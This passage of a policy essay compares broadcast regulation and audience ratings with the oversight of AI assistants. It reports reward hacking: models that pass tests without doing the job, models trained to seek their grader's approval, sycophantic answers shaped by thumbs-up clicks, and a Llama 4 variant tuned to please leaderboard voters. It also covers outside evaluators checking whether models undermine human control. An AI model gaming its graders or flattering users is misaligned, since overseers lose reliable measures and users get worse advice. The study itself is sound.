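A public broadcaster can ignore advertisers, but not the politicians who set its income and appoint its board. Private stations have a similar problem with regulators, because an official who can punish a station for serving the public badly can also punish it for criticizing the government.

### How governments apply pressure

The most direct method is to choose who is in charge. The British government picks the BBC's chair, and in 2021 Boris Johnson's government picked Richard Sharp, a former banker and Conservative donor. Sharp resigned in 2023, after an inquiry found that he should have told the selection panel about a possible conflict of interest. He had helped connect a senior official with a man who was offering to guarantee a loan to Johnson. There is no evidence that Sharp changed any programme to help Johnson, but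 he was badly placed to defend journalists who were investigating the prime minister.

Politicians can also use a broadcaster's budget to put pressure on it. In 1972 President Nixon, who disliked PBS's political journalism, vetoed a bill to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. The corporation's president resigned, and its new leaders moved to withdraw money from most of PBS's political programmes.

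The BBC's charter protects it from yearly budget votes, but ministers gain a lot of influence when the charter is about to expire. In 2015, with about 18 months left, they got the BBC to take over the cost of free television licences for people over 75, which they expected to reach about £750 million a year. The two sides settled this privately within days. The BBC later limited free licences to poorer pensioners, and so took much of the blame for ending a benefit that a government had created.

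American commercial networks get no such subsidy, but their stations need FCC licences, and their owners need FCC approval to sell those stations. The FCC has recently used both powers against the networks.

### The end of federal funding in the United States

After Nixon's veto, Congress began approving funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance, so that a president angry about a programme could not quickly cut off the money. This worked for about half a century. In July 2025 Congress took back $1.1 billion that it had already approved for the next two years. The Senate passed the bill by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 213.

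Republicans gave political bias as a main reason for cutting NPR's funding. In a 2024 essay, Uri Berliner, then a senior editor at the national radio network, wrote that he had found 87 registered Democrats and no Republicans among its editorial staff in Washington. He also reported that conservatives had fallen from 26% of NPR's audience in 2011 to 11% in 2023. NPR's managers rejected his account of the newsroom, and a colleague disputed the count. Journalists' party registration doesn't show how they reported a story. But conservatives had largely stopped listening to NPR, so their representatives had little to lose by cutting its funding.

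If the problem was national news, the cut was poorly targeted. NPR received only about 1% of its income directly from the federal government, and PBS about 15%. More than 70% of the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's money went to local stations, some of which made little or no national news. KYUK, a station in rural Alaska that broadcasts partly in the Yup'ik language, had relied on the corporation for about 70% of its budget.

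The corporation dismissed most of its staff in autumn 2025, and its board voted in January 2026 to dissolve it. Board members feared that a future government could misuse the corporation if it continued to exist without money. PBS cut its budget by about a fifth, and Arkansas's public television network decided to drop PBS to save on membership fees.

Many listeners responded by giving more. *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026) reports that South Dakota Public Broadcasting laid off the presenter Lori Walsh and cancelled her public affairs show, but donations let it bring her back as a podcaster. Donations cannot easily replace federal money everywhere, because a rural station may have few potential donors and still need to maintain transmitters across a large area.

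### The BBC's leadership crisis and its next charter

In November 2025 the Daily Telegraph published a leaked memo in which Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC on editorial standards, accused the BBC of bias on several subjects, including the war in Gaza. The most damaging example was a 2024 documentary about Donald Trump. The programme joined two parts of his 6 January 2021 speech that were more than 50 minutes apart, which made him appear to call directly for violence.

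The BBC took about a week to apologize for the edit. By then its director-general, Tim Davie, and its head of news, Deborah Turness, had resigned. The BBC denied that it was institutionally biased and refused to pay Trump compensation. Trump then sued it for up to $10 billion. Matt Brittin, a former Google executive, later became director-general.

The BBC's critics thought the episode showed that it ignored warnings until a newspaper printed them. Some of its defenders blamed political interference, and pointed to Robbie Gibb, a board member whom Johnson's government had appointed and who had been Theresa May's communications director when she was prime minister. Both complaints can be true. The edit was a serious mistake whoever exposed it, and having a former political adviser on the board made it harder for the BBC to show that it was handling the mistake impartially.

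The BBC was already short of money. The government had frozen the licence fee at £159 in 2022 and 2023. Consumer prices rose by about 18% between April 2021 and April 2023, so each fee bought about 15% less. Ministers said they froze the fee because of the cost of living, and many households did need the help. But the freeze also let the government cut the BBC's funding without asking Parliament for a new charter or naming any programme that should close.

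The BBC's current charter expires at the end of 2027. The government began its review in December 2025 with a Green Paper, a consultation document. British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review* reports that it received more than 110,000 responses. The group, which campaigns for public service broadcasting, wants the BBC to be permanent, with no need for charter renewal. The BBC has also asked for a permanent charter. It argues that nearly everyone uses its services while fewer and fewer households pay for them.

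MPs on the culture committee warned in an October 2026 report that the BBC faced managed decline without change (summarized in UK Parliament's *BBC Royal Charter Review*, 2026). Two weeks earlier, a House of Lords committee had told the government in a letter that ministers must either fund any new duties they give the BBC or accept that it will do less elsewhere, according to UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026).

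The government has not yet published its final proposals. One option is to make people who use only streaming services such as Netflix pay the licence fee. Priestley (2026) reports in *Adding streaming to the licence fee could give BBC additional £1.6 billion* that the research firm Ampere Analysis estimates this could raise another £1.6 billion a year. That would increase the BBC's income from the fee by about 40%. Some cabinet ministers objected, as did the Trump administration, which said the change would harm American companies. Timson (2026) reports in *Can Andy Burnham solve the BBC’s funding fix?* that ministers are now reconsidering a levy on every household, whether or not it watches the BBC.

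Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told MPs on 30 November that the government had not decided. He said any new system must be fair to everyone and protect the BBC, which he called "a critical national resource". Hibbs notes that a petition prompted by the streaming proposal had attracted 600,000 signatures. A household levy would make the BBC's income steadier, but dissatisfied households would lose their only form of protest.

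### How the FCC put pressure on American networks

The FCC can act against a station that deliberately falsifies the news, but it has traditionally required strong evidence of intent, such as proof that a manager told staff to invent something. In January 2025 Brendan Carr, Trump's new FCC chairman, revived complaints his predecessor had dismissed about political coverage on CBS, ABC and NBC stations. He did not revive a challenge to the licence of a Fox station in Philadelphia.

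The CBS complaint concerned how the news programme *60 Minutes* had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in the 2024 election. At the time, CBS's owner, Paramount, needed the FCC's approval for its sale to the film company Skydance. In July 2025 Paramount paid $16 million to settle a private lawsuit Trump had brought over the same interview, and the FCC approved the sale about three weeks later. Skydance promised to appoint someone to review complaints of bias at CBS and to have no diversity programmes. Carr said the lawsuit had not affected the decision and welcomed the promises as a way to restore trust in the news.

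Univision's 2007 settlement also came while a sale was pending, but the FCC was enforcing a numerical requirement. No comparable rule specifies how CBS should edit an interview.

In September 2025 Carr criticized the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel for remarks about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that companies could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates and needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion purchase, said it would stop showing Kimmel's programme. ABC then suspended it for about a week. Carr denied making a threat and said the companies had made their own business decisions. The FCC had issued no order that ABC could challenge in court.

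The next dispute was over the equal-time rule, which requires a station that gives one candidate airtime to offer the same to the candidate's opponents. News interviews are exempt, and since 2002 the FCC had granted the exemption to every similar talk show that asked, according to Freedom Forum's *What Is the Equal Opportunities Rule?*. In January 2026 the FCC said it had seen no evidence that the interviews on any current talk show would qualify for the exemption. A month later it began investigating ABC's *The View* over an interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, according to TheWrap's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Accuses Disney's ABC of 'Misinformation Campaign'*.

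The FCC argues, in a statement carried in Fox News' *FCC chair reacts to Kimmel, Colbert criticism of policy push*, that equal time produces more speech and leaves the choice to voters. This is a reasonable aim, since a popular show can help one candidate a great deal. But if eight people are standing in a primary and a show interviews one of them for ten minutes, the other seven can ask for 70 minutes between them, so the easiest way to comply is to interview none of the candidates.

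*The View* did roughly that, cutting its bookings of candidates starting in February (Tani, 2026, *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*). NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) adds that the show had no candidates on in the months before the November elections, and that Kimmel put an interview with Talarico on YouTube instead of showing it on ABC. Stations had avoided controversial subjects in much the same way under the Fairness Doctrine.

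In April 2026, shortly after another Kimmel joke angered Trump, Carr ordered all eight television stations that ABC owns to apply early for licence renewal. The renewals were not due to start until 2028. The FCC had not used this power for more than 50 years and had never used it on all of a network's own stations at once, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026).

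The official reason was an investigation into whether Disney, which owns ABC, had discriminated through its diversity policies. Carr also argued more broadly, in an interview reported by Noveck (2026) in *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, that stations get free use of airwaves worth billions of dollars and must serve the public interest in return. Congress did make that bargain, but it never defined the public interest, so a chairman can claim that almost any programme he dislikes falls short of it. In July, after ABC had declined to show a speech by Trump on its television network, Carr suggested that the refusal could affect the renewals, according to Reason's *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect* (2026).

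Disney sued in August. On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan ordered the FCC to halt the early review while the case continues. The judge found that the FCC had probably retaliated against ABC for protected speech, and said it was "not a close case". AliKhan relied heavily on public statements by Trump, who had called 11 times in two years for ABC to lose its licences. The judge also noted that Disney had answered every question in the diversity investigation, which weakens the FCC's claim that it needed an early renewal to get information. Butts (2026) reports in *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss* that the FCC will appeal.

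### How a party captured Polish television

Poland's Law and Justice party took over public broadcasting within months of winning the 2015 election. A law passed at the end of that year cut short the terms of the people running state television, TVP, and let a minister appoint their successors. The minister chose Jacek Kurski, a former politician from the party, to run TVP. More than 200 journalists at the public broadcasters lost their jobs or left over the following year or so.

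The constitutional court ruled in December 2016 that the law had wrongly excluded the country's independent broadcasting regulator from these appointments. The government did not restore the regulator's role and relied instead on a new council, most of whose members came from the governing party. Parliament later gave the public broadcasters almost 2 billion zloty (about $500 million) a year. International observers of the 2020 presidential election concluded that TVP had campaigned for the sitting president, Andrzej Duda.

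Generous public funding therefore made TVP more useful to the party that controlled it. This fits the results from Italy and South Korea, where regular viewers of public news knew no more than other people.

Undoing the capture was difficult too. After Law and Justice lost power in 2023, the new culture minister used company law to dismiss TVP's managers, because President Duda could veto any new broadcasting law. TVP's news channel went off the air for several days. Duda then vetoed money for public media, and the minister put the broadcasters into liquidation to keep control of them. Some human rights lawyers who had criticized the old TVP doubted that the minister had acted legally. The next government could use the same method to replace the managers again.

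### Which safeguards worked?

Politicians would be even more tempted to control an authority with power over what AI assistants say. Millions of viewers noticed when ABC suspended Kimmel, but if an official persuaded a company to change its assistant's instructions, a billion people might get different answers the next day without knowing it.

Multi-year funding protected American public broadcasting until one party had both the votes and the wish to end it. Britain's longer settlements avoid a yearly fight over money, but the government still froze the licence fee. Germany has done better. An independent commission works out what public broadcasters need, and the 16 states then approve the fee. When one state blocked a rise of 86 cents a month in 2020, the constitutional court imposed it the following year. The states have since failed to approve another recommended increase on time, so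 the protection is incomplete.

A fee on AI companies could fund an AI authority without annual votes in the legislature. The law would have to set the formula for the fee, or the authority might treat companies leniently in return for a larger budget.

Staggered appointments stop a new government from replacing a whole board at once. They work only if members can finish their terms and the seats are filled. The FCC has five seats, and no more than three members may come from the president's party. In November 2026 it had only three members, two of them Republicans. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) describes how the only Democrat, Anna Gomez, publicly accused the commission of censorship. She could not outvote the other two members. An AI authority could require votes from both parties before it issued any rule about political answers.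 This would often lead to deadlock, but on that subject deadlock may be safer than control by one party.

**Arm's-length bodies** keep ministers away from day-to-day decisions, but they offer little protection if ministers choose all their members. In 2009 conservative politicians on the board of ZDF, a German public broadcaster, blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief. Germany's constitutional court later ruled that politicians and officials may hold no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. Poland's constitution established an independent regulator, but the government gave the regulator's powers to another body. For an authority overseeing AI assistants, it would help to limit what it may judge as well as who sits on it. It could check whether an assistant abandons a correct answer under pressure without deciding which political views the assistant should express.

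**Judicial review** has the best recent record in the United States, but it was slow. Judge AliKhan stopped the licence review seven months after it began and three weeks after the elections that *The View* had covered without candidates. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that the judge also refused to ban informal pressure in general, because ABC had not said what future threats it expected.

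Regulators can also avoid the courts by not making a decision. The group that challenged the Fox station in Philadelphia says the FCC is doing this in the group's case, according to Law360's *FCC Evading Courts With 'Gamesmanship,' DC Circ. Told*. The FCC denies stalling and has asked the appeals court to reject the group's request.

Judicial review depends on someone being willing to sue. In 2024 Disney paid $16 million to settle a lawsuit from Trump that many lawyers thought it could have won. It fought back only under a new chief executive, when its licences were at risk. An AI company that wants government contracts might agree to change its assistant's answers, and its users would have no way of finding out. The law could require the authority to publish every request it makes about what assistants say, including informal ones, and let users as well as companies challenge them.

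## Can the measure itself be regulated?

Governments can make ratings more accurate without deciding what anyone should broadcast. A rule about counting audiences gives officials less opportunity to punish a critic than a rule about fairness does. Such rules have exposed errors and made fraud harder, but broadcasters still compete for ratings. Similarly, an audit that checked only whether an AI company had counted its thumbs-up clicks correctly would leave the company still training its assistant to get those clicks.

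### The hearings of 1963

In the early 1960s, few of the people who relied on American ratings knew how research firms produced them. In January 1963, three leading firms agreed with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading business claims, to stop overstating how accurate their ratings were. Television Digest (1963) reported that members of both congressional commerce committees welcomed the commission's action and called for better testing methods. Oren Harris, who chaired the House committee, held public hearings from March 1963 to September 1964, according to PPC Land's *Media Rating Council*.

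Investigators found that some small firms could not produce records of the surveys they had sold. Larger firms had departed from their own sampling methods, and they published figures more precise than their samples could support. Harris's staff proposed giving each rating as a range, which the broadcasters' own ratings council was inclined to oppose, according to Television Digest. Suppose a random sample of 1,200 homes gives a programme a rating of 20. The usual 95% margin of error is

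$$20\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{20\times80}{1200}}\approx20\pm2.3$$

A program with a rating of 19 might have a larger audience than one with a rating of 20. Reporting ratings as ranges would have made this obvious, but an advertiser cannot easily pay per thousand viewers when the rating is given as 17.7 to 22.3.

Harris said that broadcasters were bound to ratings with "chains of gold", a phrase Buzzard (1990) used as the title of her book, *Chains of Gold*. His committee nevertheless preferred self-regulation to a government regulator. The industry set up the Broadcast Rating Council, now the Media Rating Council, which sets minimum standards, accredits measurement services and has independent accountants audit them (Media Rating Council, *History of MRC*).

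The council cannot force a firm to change. In 2004 Nielsen began replacing diaries with people meters in large cities, and critics said the new panels undercounted Black and Hispanic viewers. At a 2005 U.S. Senate hearing, a senator complained that Nielsen would not sign the council's voluntary code without major changes. The bill under discussion would have made Nielsen accept the auditors' changes, but Congress did not pass it.

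In 2021 the council suspended its accreditation of Nielsen's national ratings after finding that the company had undercounted viewing during the pandemic. The audit put pressure on Nielsen to fix its panel, but the company could still sell ratings without accreditation. Most advertisers went on using them because they had no other measure that both buyers and sellers accepted. Nielsen regained accreditation in 2023.

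### Britain, India and the European Union

In Britain, the BBC and ITV used to measure audiences separately. ITV's figures came from meters attached to television sets, while the BBC asked people what they had watched the day before. The results often differed, and each side could quote the figures that suited it. In 1981 they replaced both systems with a joint body, the Broadcasters' Audience Research Board (BARB), which hires research firms to run a single panel. Its owners now include the main broadcasters and the advertising agencies' trade body, so buyers and sellers of advertising both have a say in the method. A drawback is that established companies also influence how quickly BARB starts to count newer rivals such as Netflix, which joined only in 2022.

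Joint ownership did not protect India's ratings from allegations of fraud. The country's Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC) belongs to broadcasters, advertisers and agencies. In October 2020 the Mumbai police accused several channels, including the news channel Republic TV, of paying households on BARC's panel a few hundred rupees a month to leave their sets on particular channels. Republic denied the accusation and called it revenge for its criticism of the police.

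BARC had meters in about 44,000 homes, but very few watched English-language news, which made those ratings cheap to rig. Suppose 40 panel homes in a city each watch an hour of English news a day, split equally among four channels, so each channel gets 10 hours of viewing. If someone pays five other panel homes to leave one channel on for six hours each, that channel's total rises from 10 hours to 40 and its share of English news viewing from 25% to 57%.

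BARC stopped publishing ratings for individual news channels within days and did not resume until March 2022. It then reported news audiences as a four-week rolling average and added independent members to its governing bodies. With the rolling average, one week of bribery in the example would raise the published figure from 10 hours to 17.5. Averaging makes a short fraud less profitable but doesn't stop one that continues for months. The government's 2025 draft rules would also require much larger panels.

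No court decided whether the fraud happened as the police described. The national agency that investigates money laundering said it had found no evidence against Republic, and in 2024 a Mumbai court let the state government, by then run by different parties, drop the case. Republic strongly supported India's governing party, and the police had answered to a state government that opposed that party. When politicians control the investigators, even a law about honest counting can therefore look like a way to attack opponents.

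The European Union's rules cover online platforms as well as television. Article 24 of the European Media Freedom Act, which has applied since August 2025, sets requirements for audience measurement, including that it be transparent, impartial and verifiable. Companies that use their own systems instead of an agreed industry standard must explain their methods free of charge to media companies and advertisers, and have an independent audit every year. The article is aimed largely at platforms that count their own audiences and sell advertising on the results. It does not specify what they should count, so a platform could comply in full while measuring only minutes watched.

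### Asking viewers how good a programme was

In 1941, the BBC began asking panels of listeners how much they had enjoyed its programmes. In the modern version of the Appreciation Index, people give each programme they watched a mark out of 10. The BBC multiplies the average mark by 10, so 8.2 becomes 82. A programme with 400,000 viewers can therefore score higher than one with 5 million.

Only people who watched a programme rate it, which avoids a common problem with surveys about taste. Time reported that the NBC executive Hugh Beville described a Pittsburgh test at FCC hearings in the early 1960s. Most people in the test said they craved opera and philosophy lectures on air, but almost none of them had watched the opera and lectures shown there that week. However, viewers have chosen the programme and mostly like it, so scores cluster in a narrow band. An 84 for a drama also means something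 different from an 84 for a quiz.

BBC commissioners therefore compare a programme with others of its type. A high score can help them defend a series with a small audience or give a slow starter more time, and a falling score can show that viewers are tiring of a hit. But the score is only one consideration. Ricky Gervais has said that the first series of his comedy *The Office* scored lower than almost anything except women's bowls. The BBC ordered a second series anyway, and the show became one of its most admired comedies. Examples of a programme saved by a good score alone are hard to find, so the index has probably influenced arguments inside the BBC more than it has influenced the schedule.

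Advertisers could have used such scores too. For years BARB ran an appreciation survey that covered commercial channels, but companies went on buying and selling advertising by audience size. Advertisers pay to reach people, and viewers who love a programme may not buy more of the products advertised during it.

Even if enjoyment made advertising more effective, it would not change prices much. At the $20 per thousand used earlier, a slot in the programme with 5 million viewers costs $100,000 and one in the smaller programme costs $8,000. If enthusiastic viewers remember advertisements 10% better, the slot in the smaller programme is worth $8,800. An American company, Television Audience Assessment, tried to sell ratings of this kind in the early 1980s but could not attract enough customers.

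Broadcasters also had little reason to pay for a measure that might make their largest audiences look less valuable. Advertisers and their agencies covered only about 15% of the cost of American broadcast ratings in the late 1980s, according to Beville's *Audience Ratings* (1988). Broadcasters and other media companies paid most of the rest.

### What could replace thumbs-up clicks?

Auditors using the Media Rating Council's methods could check whether an AI company's clicks came from real people and whether its A/B tests compared similar groups. These checks would not show whether the company was measuring the right thing. Auditors would probably have found little wrong with the clicks behind the GPT-4o update, because users really had liked those answers.

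Later regret is a more promising measure for personal advice. Anderson and colleagues propose asking volunteers days or weeks later how things turned out, first to evaluate a model and eventually, if the answers prove reliable, to train it. Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is just busy. Each comforting answer may seem reasonable, but weeks of them can delay the person in looking honestly at the situation.

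A company can make regret look rare by relying on a survey that regretful users are less likely to answer. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users regret the advice they took. If half of the satisfied users answer but only a fifth of the regretful ones do, the company gets 450 satisfied replies and 20 regretful ones. Reported regret is about 4%, not the true 10%. Surveying only people who still use the assistant would probably lower the reported figure further. The model could also learn to give advice too vague for anyone to regret following.

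With *delayed ratings*, users give the same thumbs-up or thumbs-down a week after the conversation. The delay gives them time to get over the pleasure of flattery and to see bad advice fail. But an assistant that speaks to the user every day can keep defending its advice until the rating is due. A user who was wrongly told that their sister was to blame may still believe it a week later and rate the answer highly, and the sister can't rate it at all.

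*Task success* works best where someone can check the result, as with code that has to pass a test. The model may still learn to pass the test without doing the job, or a company may improve its average by steering users away from hard tasks. A model may even learn to seek the approval of whatever grades it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this with model versions from different stages of reinforcement learning. They trained each version on synthetic documents describing the preferences of its grader and of some other authority, such as its users, and then observed whose preferences it tried to satisfy.

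Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models increasingly favoured the grader as training went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, a model whose training is publicly documented. The problem may depend on how a developer trains its model, but a high success rate alone cannot rule it out.

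Expert review can detect flattery that users enjoy. Therapists, for instance, could judge whether an answer offered sympathy without endorsing a doubtful story. Reviewing a sample is affordable. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, reviewing one in a million would cover 1,000 conversations, enough to estimate the share of flattering answers to within about three percentage points. But users would have to agree to let strangers read their conversations, and those who agree may not be typical. To train on such reviews, a developer would probably need a reward model that imitates the experts. The assistant could then learn to use therapists' phrases without learning their judgement.

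A developer can make gaming harder by keeping at least one measure out of training. Nie and colleagues also measured use in a live test, which is how they discovered that Meta's reward model had become unreliable. A regret survey could similarly show when engagement has become unreliable. But if the developer kept releasing whichever version had the least reported regret, it would gradually also select for ways of avoiding complaints.

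Anderson and colleagues recognize that follow-up surveys are noisy, may invade privacy and could impose someone else's idea of a good life. They propose a well-being mode that users can choose and leave, and would require companies to state what each mode is optimized for. This respects what people want on reflection, but people may not choose the franker mode, or may not enjoy it when they do. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted in AI, but participants in their own study were least satisfied with the accuracy-first version.

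A better measure also has to affect decisions. A company can survey users about regret every month and change nothing if its managers' bonuses depend on the number of weekly users. Blocking the launch of any model whose users report too much regret would have more effect than publishing the results in an annual report. So would tying executives' pay to the results, or letting a large customer such as a school system refuse to buy.

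### Rankings by public vote

The closest equivalent to published television ratings for AI models is Arena, a leaderboard first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into scores using the same Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use. A high rank brings publicity and can help a company attract investors and customers, so developers have reason to train for it.

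In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere or at universities, found that the contest favoured a few large developers. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If ten equally good versions are tested and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

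Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 openly downloadable models together received about 30%. Companies can use this data to train their models on what visitors ask and prefer. In one of the paper's experiments, training on more Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test made from similar prompts, but barely changed its score on a general knowledge test.

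The site's operators replied that any developer could submit models for private testing, that the statistical advantage was small, and that votes after release would correct much of it. Their reply addresses the complaint about lucky scores better than the complaint about selection. A company that tries 27 versions and releases the one voters like best has selected for approval, even if that version's score is accurate.

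In April 2025, Meta entered a special chat version of Llama 4 Maverick, known for long, cheerful answers full of emojis, and it reached second place. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. The operators said Meta had not followed their policy as they understood it and should have made clear that the model was customized to please voters. They tightened the policy and published thousands of the contests for people to inspect.

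They also added adjustments for length and formatting to the standard ranking, and tested a similar correction for emojis and cheerful tone. These changes make superficial tricks less useful, but they cannot remove voters' preference for answers that endorse their own mistaken views, a preference that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Arena's data on morals and relationships. Arena has since become a company that sells evaluations to AI developers, so, like Nielsen, it earns money from firms whose products it measures.

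### Who may see the reward signals?

Few outsiders can see the private measures developers use in training. Apart from audits required by California law, access depends mainly on what companies choose to allow. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR may publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories.

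Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore cannot check that evidence.

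OpenAI announced four narrower arrangements in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | A main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | The first phase covers one training run |
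| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether training encourages it | Four months, with restricted contact with staff |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing of results on internal models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

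OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, and researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

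METR's team at Anthropic probably has the best chance of seeing reward signals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that evaluators would help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. At OpenAI, Apollo will see selected training data and records of changes made during training, and METR will examine samples of the model's work from one run. Both groups may see reward signals. But neither company has clearly promised outsiders the right to inspect how it weights thumbs-up clicks or return visits, and none of the five assessments has sycophancy or engagement as its stated subject.

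Evaluators also cannot demand more access than companies give them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Bank examiners, by contrast, have authority that the bank cannot withdraw. Voluntary access is still useful because it lets evaluators learn what to ask for before a law gives them the right to ask.

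Outsiders have already commented on one kind of reward signal. OpenAI discovered that some of the models it uses as graders had been reading the written reasoning of the models they were scoring, and it showed its analysis to Redwood Research. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI, but it is based on the company's own account, not on an inspection of the training system.

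Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) goes further by proposing outside assessments that can cover reward signals, reward models and how a developer responded to warning signs. Because developers worry about losing trade secrets, Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or having the developer run the evaluators' checks and return only the scores. Apollo is concerned about models that secretly work against their developers, but the same access would help an auditor look for sycophancy. The auditor could ask which user approval signals went into training and how heavily each was weighted, then have the developer train a small model with and without them. Han and colleagues ran almost that experiment at Meta when they compared three weights on predicted hearts.

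## Which broadcasting rules could apply to AI assistants?

American courts let the government impose duties on broadcasters mainly because frequencies were scarce. AI assistants don't need a broadcasting frequency, so the United States probably could not impose a Fairness Doctrine on them, though it has more freedom to protect children. European governments have a broader legal basis for imposing duties on media. The chatbot laws that American states have passed since 2025 mostly protect children, and none directly controls what companies reward their models for.

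### Why broadcasters had fewer rights than newspapers

In 1964 a radio station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a preacher's attack on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book criticizing Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. Cook asked for free airtime to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to provide the airtime, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969).

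The station argued that the order violated its right to free speech under the First Amendment to the US constitution. The court answered that far more people wanted to broadcast than the available frequencies could carry. Since the government had to turn most of them away, it could require those who got a licence to share their airtime. The court added that it would reconsider if such rules reduced discussion of public issues, and by 1985 the FCC believed that they did.

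The Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion about newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). In 1972 the *Miami Herald* had published editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature. Florida law gave candidates the right to a free printed reply, but the newspaper refused to print his. The Court unanimously struck the law down, holding that the government cannot tell editors what to print. It also noted that an editor who owed a free reply for every criticism might avoid controversy. Many broadcast stations had avoided controversy for this reason under the Fairness Doctrine.

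Tornillo's side had argued that newspapers were scarce too, because few people could afford to start one and a few companies owned many of them. The court described this problem at length but still rejected the law. The leading AI assistants are also expensive to build and come from a few companies, but under *Tornillo*, high costs alone probably wouldn't justify broadcast-style duties. Two assistants can serve the same town without interfering with each other, so governments don't have to ration them.

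The Supreme Court gave a different reason for regulating broadcasters in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). One afternoon in 1973, a New York radio station played a monologue by the comedian George Carlin about words that nobody could say on air. A man who heard it in his car with his son complained, and the FCC formally warned the station. The court upheld the FCC five to four. It reasoned that broadcasts reach people in their homes, that even children too young to read can hear them, and that listeners who tune in halfway miss any warning. Under later rules, stations could air such material between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., when fewer children are listening.

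An assistant is usually easier to avoid than a broadcast. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on showing indecent material to children online, partly because internet users seldom come across it by accident. Similarly, people have to open an assistant and ask it something. The reasoning in *Pacifica* applies better to a companion chatbot that sends unprompted messages, or to a voice assistant used by a child who cannot yet read.

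Protecting children is American legislators' strongest argument, but it has limits. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011, but in 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. American law treats sexual material as a special case, so the Texas decision does not mean that a state may forbid an assistant to flatter a child.

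### What courts have left open about chatbots

The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Texas and Florida laws that stopped social media platforms from removing or hiding certain posts. The court sent both cases back to lower courts for more analysis, but the majority said that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it selects posts by its own standards, even if an algorithm applies those standards. It also said that the government may not override those choices just to produce a better balance of opinion, which would be the aim of a Fairness Doctrine for assistants.

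The majority expressly did not address algorithms that respond only to what users do and apply none of the company's own content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett went further, suggesting that if a company leaves a decision to a large language model, it is unclear whether any person has made an expressive choice for the First Amendment to protect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026) discusses her opinion at length.

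Suppose one company writes detailed principles for how its assistant should discuss religion and trains the model to follow them, while another trains its model only to get thumbs-up clicks. The first company can plausibly say that its assistant's answers express its views, but the second can't predict what its assistant will say. If courts adopt Barrett's reasoning, the more a company relied on user approval, the weaker its assistant's protection would be. Most companies combine written principles with user approval signals, so a court would have to find out how much each contributed.

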